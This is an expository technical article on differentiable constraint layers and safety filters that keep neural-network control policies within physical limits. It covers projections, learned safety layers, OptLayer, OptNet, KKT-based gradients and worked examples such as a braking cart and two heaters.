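# Differentiable layers that enforce output constraints in learned controllers and policies

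## Policies, constraints and two ways to impose them

A constraint layer is the last layer of a neural network and keeps the network's output within a fixed limit. Engineers use such layers mainly in control, where the network steers a machine (a robot arm, a vehicle, the cooling plant of a data center) and some outputs would damage the machine or injure someone nearby. The network computes an action, and if the action violates the limit, the layer replaces it with a permitted one before the machine acts. Many of these layers are differentiable, which means that gradients can be computed through the correction during training, so the network can learn with the correction in place. The usual alternative leaves the network's output unrestricted and penalizes violations during training, in the hope that they will become rare.

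### States, actions and training

The *state* of a system is a set of numbers sufficient to predict its behavior. For a robot arm, these are the angles and speeds of its joints and the positions of anything it might hit. An *action* is what the controller sets at each control cycle, such as the torque of each motor. A *policy*, or controller, is a function from states to actions. Here it is usually a neural network, $u = \pi_\theta(s)$, where $s$ is the state, $u$ the action and $\theta$ the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A real controller works from sensor readings and may not know the full state, but most work on safe control assumes that it does, as Hsu, Hu and Fisac note in their review of the field, *The Safety Filter* (2023).

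Gradient descent trains a network by reducing a loss, a number that measures how bad the network's outputs are. The gradient of the loss is the direction in weight space along which the loss grows fastest. Training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction and repeats this many thousands of times. If a skilled operator has recorded actions for many states, the loss can be the distance between the policy's action and the operator's.

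Reinforcement learning does without such recordings. The policy acts, the environment returns a number called the *reward* after each step, and training moves the weights so as to raise the expected total

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$, a number below 1, makes early rewards count for more than late ones. Nobody tells the policy in advance which actions are good. It has to try them, and an ordinary learner carries out undesired actions many times along the way, as Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues point out in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022). In a video game that costs nothing. On a factory robot it breaks things.

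### The feasible set and three kinds of limit

The *feasible set* $C(s)$ contains the actions that meet every constraint in state $s$. If the constraints are inequalities $g_i(s,u)\le 0$, then

$$C(s)=\{\,u : g_i(s,u)\le 0 \text{ for every } i\,\}.$$

A constraint layer takes the network's raw output, the *proposed action*, and returns a member of $C(s)$, often the closest one (a *projection*). How hard $C(s)$ is to write down depends on what the constraint limits.

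Some limits apply to the action itself. A motor can deliver only so much torque, and an engineer can check whether a proposed torque exceeds that limit without knowing how the machine moves. *OptLayer* (Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana, 2017) uses a robot arm whose action is the change in each joint angle over one time step, so a limit on joint speed is a constant bound on the action. The limit on joint position depends on the state, since a joint that is 3° from its stop can move at most 3° toward it. But calculating this bound takes only one subtraction, because the model assumes that the joint moves exactly as commanded.

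Limits on the state are usually harder to enforce than limits on the action. Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues give two examples in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (2018): a data center must stay below certain temperatures, and a vehicle must keep its distance from obstacles. In the data center, the policy controls the temperature only indirectly, by choosing a setting for the cooling equipment. Turning the temperature limit into a set of permitted settings therefore requires a model of the physics that connects the two.

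Other limits apply to a total over time, such as the energy a robot uses in a shift. The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process, in which every step has a cost $c_t$ and the policy must keep the expected total within a budget, $\mathbb{E}[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t]\le d$. In *State-wise Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2023) contrast this with the stricter requirement that $c_t\le w$ at every step. Suppose the cost is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise, and the budget is 0.01. Ignoring the discount, a policy that crashes in one run out of a hundred meets the budget exactly. Such averaging is acceptable for energy use, but not for a robot that may release a glass only when it stands on a stable surface, one of the cases Zhao and colleagues use to motivate per-step limits.

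A layer that constrains one action at a time can still enforce a strict budget if the designer adds the running total to the state. A budget of at most 100 kJ per shift then becomes an ordinary limit on the state, requiring that the energy used so far in the shift never exceed 100 kJ.

### Discouraging a violation or ruling it out

A *soft constraint* acts only during training. In the simplest version, the designer subtracts a penalty from the reward whenever the policy breaks the limit, and leaves the final network as it is. The size of the penalty matters a lot. Pham and colleagues trained a simulated two-joint arm to reach a target without touching an obstacle, using four penalty sizes. With a penalty of 20 per collision, the arm never learned to avoid the obstacle, because rushing to the target and sometimes hitting something earned more reward. With a penalty of 1,000, it stayed near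 its starting position and ignored the targets. Penalties of 100 and 200 led to similar rewards, but the larger one halved the number of collisions. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the policy has to break the limit often enough to learn from the bad consequences, as Dalal and colleagues observe.

Training with soft constraints gives a policy that tends to satisfy its constraints but isn't guaranteed to, and the evidence that it does is a count of violations on test cases. If a trained policy completes 1,000 test runs without a violation, and those runs are independent samples of the conditions of use, the 95% confidence bound on the violation rate is about 3 in 1,000. A machine that makes 1,000 runs a day could therefore average three violations a day without contradicting the test. The bound no longer applies once conditions drift away from those tested. Krasowski and colleagues note that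 even a policy trained with a correctly specified reward may fail in states unlike those it learned from. They also see a lot of potential for soft constraints where a failure does little damage, since these constraints need no model of the machine or its surroundings.

A *hard constraint* holds for every output by construction. Write $L$ for the constraint layer. In the ideal case, for every state $s$ in which $C(s)$ is not empty, and for every setting of the weights $\theta$,

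$$L\big(s,\pi_\theta(s)\big)\in C(s).$$

This guarantee doesn't depend on training. It holds for random initial weights as well as for the finished policy, and it covers states that no training run ever visited. Papers on new layers state their results in roughly this form, with qualifications that depend on the constraints. *CAffNet* (Zhao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) proves adherence for all inputs when the constraints are affine, meaning that their boundaries are flat. For curved constraints, *HardNet++* (Goertzen, Alim and colleagues, 2026) uses an iterative correction and proves the slightly weaker result that, under certain regularity conditions, the error shrinks below any tolerance the user picks. The iterations also take time and memory, which *Scaling Up Nonlinear Constraint Enforcement in Neural Networks via Adaptive Screening* (2026) aims to reduce.

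The formula puts the output in $C(s)$, but whether this is safe depends on whether $C(s)$ is the right set. For a physical system, Krasowski and colleagues require a model whose predictions cover everything the real system might do. Without one, they say, the provable methods don't apply. Many layers don't meet this requirement. Zhao and colleagues class several projection methods as safe only "after convergence", because those methods learn the limit from data, and an output corrected toward a badly estimated limit can still violate the true one. Hsu and colleagues argue that a safety guarantee covers only one specified class of failure, under stated conditions, and so reject the common complaint that such guarantees aim at "absolute safety".

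It also does not cover whether the machine does its job. A robot that never moves will never run into anything, but Hsu and colleagues note that some customers may be dissatisfied with it.

### A cart, a wall and a weak brake

Consider a cart that rolls toward a wall. It is $d$ meters from the wall and moves toward it at $v$ meters per second. The action $u$ is its acceleration toward the wall, so braking means negative $u$, and the brake can give at most 2 m/s²:

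$$\dot d=-v,\qquad \dot v=u,\qquad u\ge -2.$$

The dots denote rates of change. Under full braking the cart needs $v/2$ seconds and $v^2/4$ meters to stop. At 4 m/s that is 2 seconds and 4 meters.

The limit on the action is $u\ge-2$, and a layer can enforce it by replacing anything below −2 with −2. The limit on the state is $d\ge 0$, and an action within the brake's range can still lead to a violation of it. If the cart is 5 m from the wall and moving at 4 m/s, full braking stops it with 1 m to spare. If the policy instead proposes $u=0$, the cart coasts and uses up that meter in a quarter of a second. After half a second it is 3 m from the wall, still moving at 4 m/s, and a collision is unavoidable. Even with full braking from that point, it hits the wall one second later at 2 m/s.

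A layer that looked only one step ahead would not help. Suppose the controller acts ten times a second and the layer permits any action that leaves $d\ge0$ at the end of the step. In one step the cart covers $0.1v+0.005u$ meters. Coasting at 4 m/s passes this check at 5 m, at 4.6 m, and so on down to 0.6 m. At 0.2 m, passing the check requires braking at 40 m/s², twenty times what the brake can give. The feasible set is empty, so the layer has no correct action to return. Engineers call this *infeasibility*, and here it comes without warning because coasting still passed the check one step earlier.

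So while the cart moves toward the wall, it can avoid a collision exactly when $d\ge v^2/4$, a stricter condition than $d\ge0$. LaValle (2020), in *The region of inevitable collision*, works through nearly the same example, a point mass with bounded force, and shows that the region where collision is inevitable grows with the square of the speed. Roboticists also call states in this region "inevitable collision states", which *Inevitable collision states* defines for both fixed and moving obstacles. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, consider this the fundamental problem of safety-critical control. They give the example of a car approaching stopped traffic at speed, where accelerating causes no collision now but may leave the car unable to stop in time later.

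An obvious fix is a safety margin. Dalal and colleagues used one in a simulated corridor of width 1, where their layer treated the last 0.05 before each wall as off limits so that corrections began a few steps early. This works when actions take effect quickly and speeds stay low, as in the systems they had in mind. A fixed margin for the cart would have to cover the worst case, which is 4 m for a top speed of 4 m/s and 16 m for 8 m/s. The cart could then never get closer to the wall than that, even at walking pace.

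The cart is also unusually easy because two numbers describe its state and a one-line formula gives the boundary of its safe region. For general systems, Hsu and colleagues report that the computation needed to find the largest safe region on a grid grows exponentially with the number of state variables, which limits the method to about six variables. A control barrier function is a function of the state that gives a sufficient limit on the action for safety. Using one avoids the grid computation, but the safe region is smaller and someone still has to find the function.

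### From refineries to network layers

Controllers that solve a constrained optimization problem while the plant runs are decades older than constraint layers. Charles Cutler, an engineer at Shell, proposed one in 1969 as a doctoral project. He wanted to use linear programming to choose how to move a plant's inputs, and his requirements included the limited range of a valve. He got the chance to test the idea in 1973, when a strike left him locked in Shell's New Orleans refinery for three or four months, managing the unit he wanted to control. *Origins of Dynamic Matrix Control* (Skogestad and Adams, 2025) describes this history and reprints the proposal.

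The version that Cutler and a colleague published in 1980 used ordinary least squares without hard limits. García and Morshedi added those limits in 1986 by having the controller solve a *quadratic program* online, minimizing a quadratic function under linear constraints. According to Rawlings (2013), in *Model Predictive Control*, only hard input limits separated the industrial method from existing linear theory. Industry still adopted the method, and a 2003 survey that Rawlings cites counted 4,542 applications, nearly half in oil refining.

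*OptNet* (Amos and Kolter, 2017) brought this tradition to neural networks by making a quadratic program into a layer. The layer outputs the program's solution, and exact gradients pass back through it, even when the program has inequality constraints. The paper also introduced a solver that handled batches of small programs on a graphics processor over 100 times faster than the leading commercial solvers. In its main demonstration, a network learned the constraints of 4×4 Sudoku from example puzzles, without access to the rules. A safety engineer wants nearly the opposite, which is to make a network obey constraints that are already known.

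In September 2017, Pham and colleagues reversed this approach by writing the constraints of a robot arm by hand and putting the quadratic program after a reinforcement-learning policy. They ran the result on a real industrial arm. In 2018, Dalal and colleagues replaced the solver with a formula that takes three lines of code and assumes that at most one constraint matters at a time. They called the result a *safety layer*. It also replaces the handwritten constraints with a learned model of how each safety-relevant quantity responds to an action, trained on 1,000 episodes of random behavior per task. This saves an expert from writing the constraints but makes the limit itself a learned estimate.

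## Projecting an action onto the feasible set

Most constraint layers replace a forbidden action with the closest permitted one, because a small change usually disturbs the task less than a large one. But the distance is measured between lists of motor commands, and a small change in a car's steering can disturb the task more than a large change in throttle. Designers can allow for this by weighting some components of the action more heavily in the distance.

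### The closest permitted action

Write $\hat u$ for the proposed action and $C$ for the feasible set in the current state. The projection of $\hat u$ onto $C$ is

$$P_C(\hat u)=\arg\min_{u\in C}\|u-\hat u\|^2 .$$

Projecting onto $C$ gives exactly one action if $C$ is nonempty, closed and convex. The cart 0.2 m from the wall had an empty feasible set, so there was nothing to project onto. A closed set includes its boundary. If the limit were $u<1$ and the policy proposed 2, no permitted action would be the closest, because 0.99 is closer than 0.9, 0.999 is closer still, and so on. If the limit is $u\le 1$, the closest permitted action is 1.

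A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. A convex feasible set has only one action closest to the proposal $\hat u$. If two different permitted actions $p$ and $q$ were both at the smallest distance $r$ from $\hat u$, their midpoint would also be permitted, and its squared distance from $\hat u$ would be $r^2-\|p-q\|^2/4$, which is less than $r^2$. Projecting two proposals onto a convex set also never moves them farther apart, so a small change in the proposal can't cause a larger change in the projected action. A nonconvex set can lack both properties. If a robot heading straight for a pillar must steer at least 10° to one side to miss it, steering 10° left and 10° right are equally close to going straight, and a slight change in the proposal can flip the correction from one side to the other.

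### A learned limit and one multiplier

In the safety layer of Dalal and colleagues, each limit applies to a measured quantity such as a temperature, which they call a *safety signal*. Let $z_i(s)$ be the value of signal $i$ in state $s$, and $z_i^{\max}$ its limit. A small neural network takes the state and outputs a vector $g_i(s)$ with one entry for each component of the action. Each entry estimates how much the signal will change over the next step per unit of that component:

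$$z_i(s')\approx z_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top u,$$

where $s'$ is the next state. The network learns from single transitions (a state, an action and the state that followed) by minimizing the squared prediction error. The transitions can come from old logs, even if human operators produced them and nobody could write down the policy they followed.

The prediction can depend on the state in a complicated way, but it is linear in the action. The limit therefore becomes $g_i(s)^\top u\le z_i^{\max}-z_i(s)$, which has a flat boundary in the space of actions. The shortest way to a flat boundary runs at right angles to it, along its normal $g_i(s)$. So the corrected action is $\hat u-\lambda_i g_i(s)$ for some number $\lambda_i\ge0$, and requiring it to land on the boundary gives

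$$\lambda_i=\max\left(0,\ \frac{z_i(s)+g_i(s)^\top\hat u-z_i^{\max}}{g_i(s)^\top g_i(s)}\right).$$

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. If it is negative, the proposal already meets the limit and $\lambda_i$ is zero. The standard name for $\lambda_i$ is the *multiplier* of the constraint.

Suppose a controller sets two heaters in a room that is at 24 °C and must not exceed 27 °C. The network predicts that each heater will add 1 °C per unit of its setting, so $g=(1,1)$ and the limit is $u_1+u_2\le3$. The policy proposes $(3,2)$. The predicted overshoot is 2 and $g^\top g=2$, so the multiplier is $2/2=1$ and the layer returns $(3,2)-1\cdot(1,1)=(2,1)$. Turning down only the first heater, to $(1,2)$, would also meet the limit, but that point is 2 units from the proposed action, while $(2,1)$ is about 1.4 units away.

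The projection takes very little compute and is differentiable almost everywhere, so gradients can pass through it. The gradients lose some information because the projection also maps $(4,3)$ to $(2,1)$, and the learner can't distinguish the two proposals.

Dalal and colleagues first tried a more flexible network that took both the state and the action as input. The limit then had no simple shape, so they had to use gradient descent at every control step to find a safe action. This worked, but it was slow and sensitive to the step size, and it needed a hand-tuned penalty for every limit.

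### When several limits matter at once

With several constraints, the layer computes a multiplier for each one but applies only the correction with the largest multiplier. This assumes that at most one constraint is *active*, meaning that its boundary restricts the projected action. Dalal and colleagues consider this assumption reasonable for a robot avoiding obstacles, because only one obstacle is closest at a time.

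The assumption fails at corners of the feasible set. If the limits are $u_1\le1$ and $u_2\le1$ and the policy again proposes $(3,2)$, the multipliers are 2 and 1, so the layer corrects only the first component and returns $(1,2)$, which violates the second limit. The closest permitted action is $(1,1)$. The layer can also return a forbidden action when the proposal violates only one limit. With the limits $u_1+u_2\le3$ and $u_2\ge1.5$, the proposal $(3,2)$ violates only the first. Correcting for that limit gives $(2,1)$, which violates the second. The true projection is $(1.5,1.5)$.

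The formula can also fail when the assumption holds, because the size of a multiplier depends on the units of its constraint. Suppose the limits are $u_1\le1$ and $u_1+u_2\le4$. The closest permitted action to $(3,2)$ is $(1,2)$, where only the first limit is active. The multipliers are 2 and 0.5, so the layer corrects the first limit and returns the right answer. If the first limit is instead written as $10u_1\le10$, for example because its signal was recorded in millimeters rather than centimeters, its multiplier drops to 0.2. The layer then corrects the second limit and returns $(2.5,1.5)$, which violates the first. The published proof misses this case because it assumes that if the corrected action is strictly inside a limit, the proposal met that limit too. Dividing each constraint by the length of its normal before computing the multipliers fixes the error. The largest multiplier then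 always belongs to the limit that the proposal exceeds by the greatest distance, which is the right one to correct under the one-constraint assumption. The error probably had little effect on the paper's own experiments, where every signal was a distance to a wall.

An obvious next step is to correct all the violated limits together. Goel (2026), in *Exactness Certificates for Closed-Form CBF Safety-Filter Projections*, works out when this gives the true projection. Stack the normals of the violated limits as the rows of a matrix $A$ and their bounds in a vector $b$. The smallest change that puts the action on all of these boundaries at once is

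$$u=\hat u-A^\top\lambda,\qquad \lambda=(AA^\top)^{-1}(A\hat u-b),$$

provided that no normal is a combination of the others. Goel proves that $u$ is the true projection exactly when it passes two checks: $u$ meets every limit, including those that $\hat u$ already met, and no entry of $\lambda$ is negative. A controller can run both checks at every step.

The checks always succeed when the normals are all perpendicular to each other, as they are for the limits $u_1\le1$ and $u_2\le1$. The example with $u_2\ge1.5$ fails the first check. The limits $u_1\le1$ and $u_1+u_2\le4$ fail the second. Moving $(3,2)$ onto both boundaries gives $(1,3)$, with multipliers 3 and −1. That action is permitted, but $(1,2)$ is also permitted and is closer to $(3,2)$. The negative multiplier shows that the action didn't need to be on the boundary $u_1+u_2=4$.

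When a check fails, Goel's method searches by guessing which constraints are active and applying the same formula and checks, stopping at the first guess that passes. In a simulation of a point mass moving past two circular obstacles, the method matched a standard QP solver to within $10^{-7}$ and took 17 microseconds per step on average, against 658 for the solver. The advantage was much smaller on the slowest step, which determines whether a real-time controller keeps up. That step took 3.8 milliseconds, against 20 for the solver.

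The search is practical only if there are few sets to try. *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation* (Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues, 2025) handles any number of linear constraints by deriving a projection formula for each possible set of active constraints. The number of sets grows combinatorially, so the paper's controller first tries the set from the previous step and searches only if that set fails the checks. In a simulation of an aircraft's roll and yaw, it searched at only 8 of 3,000 steps. On random problems, trying every set was faster than a leading solver when the action had many components and there were few constraints, but slower when the action had few components and there were many constraints. For linear systems, *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and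 colleagues, 2026) identifies conditions under which no search is necessary. If the distance has suitable weights, a simple clamping formula gives the exact projection.

A machine can exceed its limits even when the projection is exact. In *CALOS*, Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) put a projection layer on a simulated quadrotor, with five constraints on three torques. Four are meant to keep roll and pitch within 60°, and the fifth makes a combined measure of tilt error and rotation speed shrink. There are only 26 possible active sets, few enough to try them all at every step in 4,096 parallel simulations. The quadrotor never exceeded its roll limit on the training trajectory. When it started far from its path, it rolled as far as 99.9°, even though the layer found a torque that met all five constraints at every step. This is probably because the constraints don't account for how much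 torque the motors can deliver. Cesareo and colleagues suggest including such starts in training. They also tested an inexact projection that takes less compute. It kept the roll below 72° in the same test, though with a separately trained policy.

### Four simulated tasks

Dalal and colleagues tested their layer on two tasks with a ball and two with a spaceship. In the ball tasks, the policy sets the ball's velocity to keep it near a target that jumps to a new place every two seconds. The ball moves along a line of length 1 in one task and inside a cube with sides of length 1 in the other. In the spaceship tasks, the policy sets the forces that steer the ship, and it receives 1,000 points only for reaching a target. One spaceship task takes place in a corridor and the other in a diamond-shaped arena. In all four tasks, hitting the boundary ends the episode.

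The researchers used the 1,000 random episodes for each task to fit a network with ten hidden neurons to each safety signal. They set the safety margin to 0.1 for the ball and 0.05 for the spaceship. They then trained policies from ten random seeds with deep deterministic policy gradient, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. After every training episode, they ran an evaluation episode and checked whether it ended in a violation.

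They compared the layer with *reward shaping*, here a penalty for coming within some margin of a wall. The penalty was 1 for the ball and 1,000 for the spaceship, and they tried six margins between 0.08 and 0.23. At every margin, a significant share of the episodes ended in a violation. The best margin differed from task to task, with no clear trend. With the safety layer, there were no violations in any task with any seed. Policies with the layer also learned faster, and in the spaceship tasks they were the only ones that learned to reach the target.

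The setup explains part of this advantage. Because a collision ends the episode, a spaceship without the layer rarely survives long enough to find the reward. The comparison also varied the margin but not the size of the penalty, although penalty size had made a large difference for the two-joint arm of Pham and colleagues. The count of violations excludes the 1,000 initial random episodes, which could also end at a wall. On a real machine, Dalal and colleagues would have a conservative backup controller take over before a collision.

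The layer had zero violations in the experiments, but this isn't guaranteed. It keeps the *predicted* signal within its limit, and the paper proves no bound on how far the real signal can differ from the prediction. Low test error isn't much reassurance either. When the researchers collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the networks predicted more accurately but the layer worked less well.

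The ball and the spaceship in the four tasks follow simple dynamics, and the layer did much worse on harder simulations. *Implicit Safe Set Algorithm for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which proposes a rival method, retested it on eight tasks from Safety Gym, a benchmark in which a simulated robot has to avoid hazards while reaching a goal or pushing a box. The safety cost per episode was between 90% and 108% of an unconstrained policy's in seven of the tasks, and 69% in the other. The paper attributes this to the linear model, which is inaccurate when the dynamics are strongly nonlinear, and also notes that a permitted action may not exist. In one unsafe state picked at random, no available action improved a signal based on distance alone, but some did once the signal included the speed of approach. In *GUARD* (2023), another benchmark, the linear model was highly effective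 on two simpler robots, a drone and a three-joint arm, but costs rose sharply on the more complex Ant robot.

### Handwritten limits and a full solver

OptLayer uses handwritten constraints and a full QP solver, so it needs neither a learned model nor the one-constraint assumption. In their main experiments, Pham and colleagues used a UR5, an industrial arm with six joints. It had 36 limits on joint position, speed and torque, and another 20 to prevent collisions. Software read the joint limits from a standard description file of a kind that manufacturers often publish. The collision limits took more manual work, because someone had to build a convex shape around every link so that the software could compute distances quickly.

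A collision limit applies when part of the arm comes within a set distance of an obstacle. The maximum approach speed then falls linearly with distance, reaching zero at a smaller security distance. For example, with distances of 20 cm and 10 cm and a top approach speed of 0.2 m/s, the arm could approach at up to 0.1 m/s when it was 15 cm away, and would have to move away if it were closer than 10 cm.

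With 56 limits and six joints, there are up to 37 million active sets to try. OptLayer instead uses an interior-point method, which finds the projection by solving a sequence of linear systems, each differentiable. It typically converged in about five iterations, but Pham and colleagues always ran ten so that they could solve many problems in parallel. The layer added about 4 milliseconds to a 60-millisecond training step.

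In simulation, the unconstrained policy learned to reach its targets but still collided with things after 7,000 episodes. The policy with OptLayer had no collisions. On the real arm, the unconstrained policy knocked down a balloon in front of the target, while a policy trained with OptLayer reached around it. When the experimenters moved the obstacle toward the arm, the arm moved away. They also trained a policy from scratch on the real arm, with a fixed target and a cake as the obstacle, and in six hours the arm never touched the cake.

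Handwritten limits can also be wrong. Pham and colleagues used a camera and printed markers to locate obstacles for the arm, and they warn that even a well-defined constraint may depend on the accuracy of such a system. They also acknowledge that constraints are hard to write down when the robot's dynamics are uncertain. But an engineer can check a joint limit against the manufacturer's specification, while no such document exists for a slope that a network has estimated from random episodes.

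## Optimization layers and their gradients

Backpropagation computes the gradient of the loss by working backward through the network and multiplying by each layer's *Jacobian*, the matrix of derivatives of the layer's outputs with respect to its inputs. The one-multiplier formula of Dalal and colleagues consists of ordinary arithmetic, so standard software can differentiate it. A QP solver iterates to its answer, and differentiating through every iteration takes a lot of computation. Amos and Kolter's OptNet instead differentiates the equations that the solution satisfies, regardless of how the solver found it.

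### The equations behind a solution

An OptNet layer outputs the solution of

$$\min_z\ \tfrac12 z^\top Qz+q^\top z\quad\text{subject to}\quad Az=b,\quad Gz\le h.$$

Any of $Q$, $q$, $A$, $b$, $G$ and $h$ may depend on the output of earlier layers. The layer projects a proposed action $\hat u$ when $z$ is the action $u$, $Q$ is the identity matrix and $q=-\hat u$. The objective then equals half the squared distance to $\hat u$, apart from a constant that doesn't affect which action minimizes it.

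If the objective is convex, $z$ is a solution exactly when there are multipliers $\nu$ and $\lambda$ that satisfy the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions together with $z$:

$$\begin{aligned}
&Qz+q+A^\top\nu+G^\top\lambda=0,\\
&Az=b,\quad Gz\le h,\\
&\lambda\ge0,\quad \lambda_i\,(Gz-h)_i=0\ \text{ for every } i.
\end{aligned}$$

The first line requires the constraints to balance the slope of the objective, so that no permitted step from $z$ lowers the objective. The second requires $z$ to be feasible. The third allows an inequality to contribute to the balance only if $z$ lies on its boundary, and only by pushing $z$ back toward the feasible side.

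### One linear system

If the proposal changes slightly, the solution has to move in such a way that these equations still hold. Take the two heaters with the limit $u_1+u_2\le3$. The proposal was $(3,2)$, the projection was $(2,1)$ and the multiplier was 1. The KKT equations are

$$u_1-\hat u_1+\lambda=0,\qquad u_2-\hat u_2+\lambda=0,\qquad \lambda\,(u_1+u_2-3)=0.$$

Differentiating the third equation with the product rule gives $\lambda(du_1+du_2)+(u_1+u_2-3)\,d\lambda=0$. At the solution $\lambda=1$ and $u_1+u_2=3$, so the three differentiated equations are

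$$\begin{bmatrix}1&0&1\\0&1&1\\1&1&0\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix}du_1\\du_2\\d\lambda\end{bmatrix}=
\begin{bmatrix}d\hat u_1\\d\hat u_2\\0\end{bmatrix}.$$

The last row means that $du_1+du_2=0$. Adding the first two rows then gives $d\lambda=(d\hat u_1+d\hat u_2)/2$, and substituting this back gives

$$\begin{bmatrix}du_1\\du_2\end{bmatrix}=
\begin{bmatrix}0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&0.5\end{bmatrix}
\begin{bmatrix}d\hat u_1\\d\hat u_2\end{bmatrix}.$$

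The 2×2 matrix is the Jacobian of the projection. If the policy raises its first proposed setting from 3 to 3.2, the output moves from $(2,1)$ to $(2.1,0.9)$, which is still on the boundary. If it instead raises both settings by 0.2, the output doesn't change, so the gradient in that direction is zero.

For the general QP, when only $q$ changes, the same steps lead to

$$\begin{bmatrix}Q&G^\top&A^\top\\ D(\lambda)G&D(Gz-h)&0\\ A&0&0\end{bmatrix}
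\begin{bmatrix}dz\\d\lambda\\d\nu\end{bmatrix}=
\begin{bmatrix}-dq\\0\\0\end{bmatrix},$$

where $D(\cdot)$ puts the entries of a vector on the diagonal of a matrix. Backpropagation doesn't need the whole Jacobian, only its transpose times the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. One solve with the transposed matrix gives this product.

Computing the gradient requires solving a linear system, which takes little time in OptNet because its interior-point solver already factorizes nearly the same matrix at every iteration. Factorizing takes time proportional to the cube of the matrix's size, while reusing the last factorization for the gradient takes time proportional to the square. The forward solve takes longer, at 0.18 seconds on a GPU for a batch of 128 random QPs, each with 100 variables and 100 inequalities. In 2017 Amos and Kolter considered layers practical up to about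 1,000 dimensions, and substantially fewer for real-time use. Even the real-time limit is high enough for projecting the action of a six-joint arm.

### Writing the problem in ordinary notation

An OptNet user has to put the problem into the form above by hand, which is tedious and easy to get wrong. Agrawal, Amos and colleagues (2019) automated this step in *Differentiable Convex Optimization Layers* with software that extends CVXPY, a Python package in which users write a convex problem much as they would on paper. The user marks some symbols as variables, whose values the solver computes, and others as parameters, whose values come from the rest of the network.

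The software translates the problem into a *cone program*, a standard form that minimizes $c^\top x$ subject to $b-Ax\in\mathcal K$, where $\mathcal K$ is a convex cone, usually built from a few simple ones. For the heaters, the user would minimize $\|u-\hat u\|$ subject to $u_1+u_2\le3$. The software adds a variable $t$ for the distance and minimizes $t$ subject to $\|u-\hat u\|\le t$ and $3-u_1-u_2\ge0$. The first constraint describes a cone in the space of $t$ and $u-\hat u$, and the second uses the cone of nonnegative numbers. The proposal $\hat u$ appears only in $b$, as $-\hat u$.

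A layer of this kind has three stages. The first maps the parameters to $A$, $b$ and $c$, the second solves the cone program, and the third extracts the user's variables from the solution, here by dropping $t$. Agrawal and colleagues restrict what users may write so that the first and third stages are always affine (linear plus a constant), so their derivatives are fixed matrices. For example, a user may not multiply two parameters $p_1$ and $p_2$, but can add a variable $s$, require $s=p_2$ and write $p_1s$ instead. The derivative of the second stage comes from the optimality conditions of the cone program, as in OptNet, and the chain rule combines the three derivatives.

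The restriction also saves time, because the software analyzes the problem once and afterward only multiplies the parameters by a stored matrix. For a logistic regression problem, this cut the translation time from 19 milliseconds to 1.5. The layer was about as fast as OptNet's solver on dense QPs with 128 variables and about five times faster on sparse QPs with 1,024 variables.

Later software is mostly designed to make the solver interchangeable or to reduce computation in the backward pass. *A Penalty Approach for Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2026) does both. It accepts the output of any convex QP solver and replaces the KKT system in the backward pass with a smaller one that has no unknown multipliers. Hardware support has been uneven. *A Fully First-Order Layer for Differentiable Optimization* (2025) compared its method with five others, all on CPUs,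 citing a lack of GPU solvers that handle batches.

### Where the derivative does not exist

If the policy proposes $(2,1)$, which is exactly on the heaters' limit, the projection does not change it, so the multiplier and $u_1+u_2-3$ are both zero. The last row of the 3×3 matrix is then all zeros, and the system has no unique solution. The projection has a kink at this point, like $\max(0,x)$ at zero. The Jacobian is the identity matrix just below the limit, where proposals pass through unchanged, and the matrix with entries ±0.5 just above it.

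Amos and Kolter prove that such points have measure zero if $Q$ is positive definite and the rows of $A$ are linearly independent, so a proposal drawn from a continuous distribution would almost never land on one. But points close to a kink also cause trouble, because solvers stop with small errors. Suppose the solver stops with a multiplier of $10^{-6}$ and the output $10^{-6}$ below the limit. Dividing the last row by $10^{-6}$ gives $du_1+du_2-d\lambda=0$, and the Jacobian has rows $(2/3,-1/3)$ and $(-1/3,2/3)$, which is wrong on both sides of the kink. *Differentiation Through Black-Box Quadratic Programming Solvers* (2024) computes gradients from the set of active constraints, but near a kink an approximate solution often isn't accurate enough to determine which constraints are active.

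Agrawal and colleagues use a least-squares solution when their linear system isn't invertible, and call the result a heuristic. Yang, Gu and Yuan (2026), in *Efficient and provably convergent end-to-end training*, have a better-founded answer for projections onto flat-sided sets. They use the formula

$$J=I-H(H^\top H)^{-1}H^\top,$$

where the columns of $H$ are the normals of the equality constraints and the active inequalities. It removes the part of any change that would cross an active boundary. For the heaters $H=(1,1)^\top$, which again gives entries of ±0.5. If some normals are combinations of others, the inverse doesn't exist and a pseudoinverse takes its place, so the formula always returns a matrix. At a kink this matrix isn't a derivative in the ordinary sense, but Yang and colleagues prove that backpropagation can still use it consistently, and they give convergence guarantees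 for training with Adam, a popular version of gradient descent.

### Backpropagating through the solver instead

The alternative to this *implicit differentiation* is *unrolling*, which treats each iteration of the solver as a network layer and backpropagates through all of them. Unrolling requires no theory of optimality conditions, and automatic differentiation handles most of the gradient computation if the solver's steps are simple.

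Unrolling needs a lot of memory because the backward pass uses every intermediate result. *The Power Watershed as a Differentiable Segmentation Layer* (2026) measured memory use for a layer that divides images into regions. On a batch of 16 images, unrolling used 0.55 GB for 20 solver steps and 4.9 GB for 200, while implicit differentiation used 0.09 GB regardless of the number of steps. Unrolling's backward pass also takes longer as the number of steps grows. With implicit differentiation, the backward pass through an interior-point solver is one linear solve, however many iterations the solver took (*Sequential Portfolio Optimizer (SPO-CPU and SPO-GPU)*, 2026).

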